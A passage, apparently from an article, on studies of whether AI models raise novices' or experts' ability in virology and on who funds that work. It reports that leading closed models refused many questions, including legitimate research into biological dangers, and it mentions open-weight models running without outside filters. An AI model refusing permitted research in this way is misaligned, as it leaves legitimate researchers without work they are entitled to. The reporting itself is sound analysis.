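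The leading closed models refused many of Lee and colleagues' questions, particularly those about viruses. This suggests that the safeguards interfere with more advanced work, including legitimate research into biological dangers. The open-weight models were a gap in these protections because users can run them without an outside filter.

Steph Guerra, who had built up biological testing at NIST, co-wrote the study. Its funders include Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Even research that goes beyond novices comes from the small circle of experts and donors that was advising governments and developers in 2023. RAND says its donors have no influence over its findings, and the study's mixed findings make that easy to believe.

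There are still good reasons to start with novices. Amateurs vastly outnumber trained virologists, so even a small increase in their ability could add many possible attackers. Novices are also easy to recruit, whereas experts are scarce, expensive and very different from one another. The forecasters whom Parry and colleagues surveyed thought that success at the Boston tasks would be a good predictor of whether someone could make a more dangerous virus. Several developers' frameworks do have a separate threshold for experts.

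But there is much less evidence for the higher thresholds. The GovAI essay calls for pilot studies of expert uplift to begin now, because such trials will be much harder to design and run. Until someone completes one, developers will base their safeguards against skilled attackers on written tests, specialists' opinions and trials with novices.
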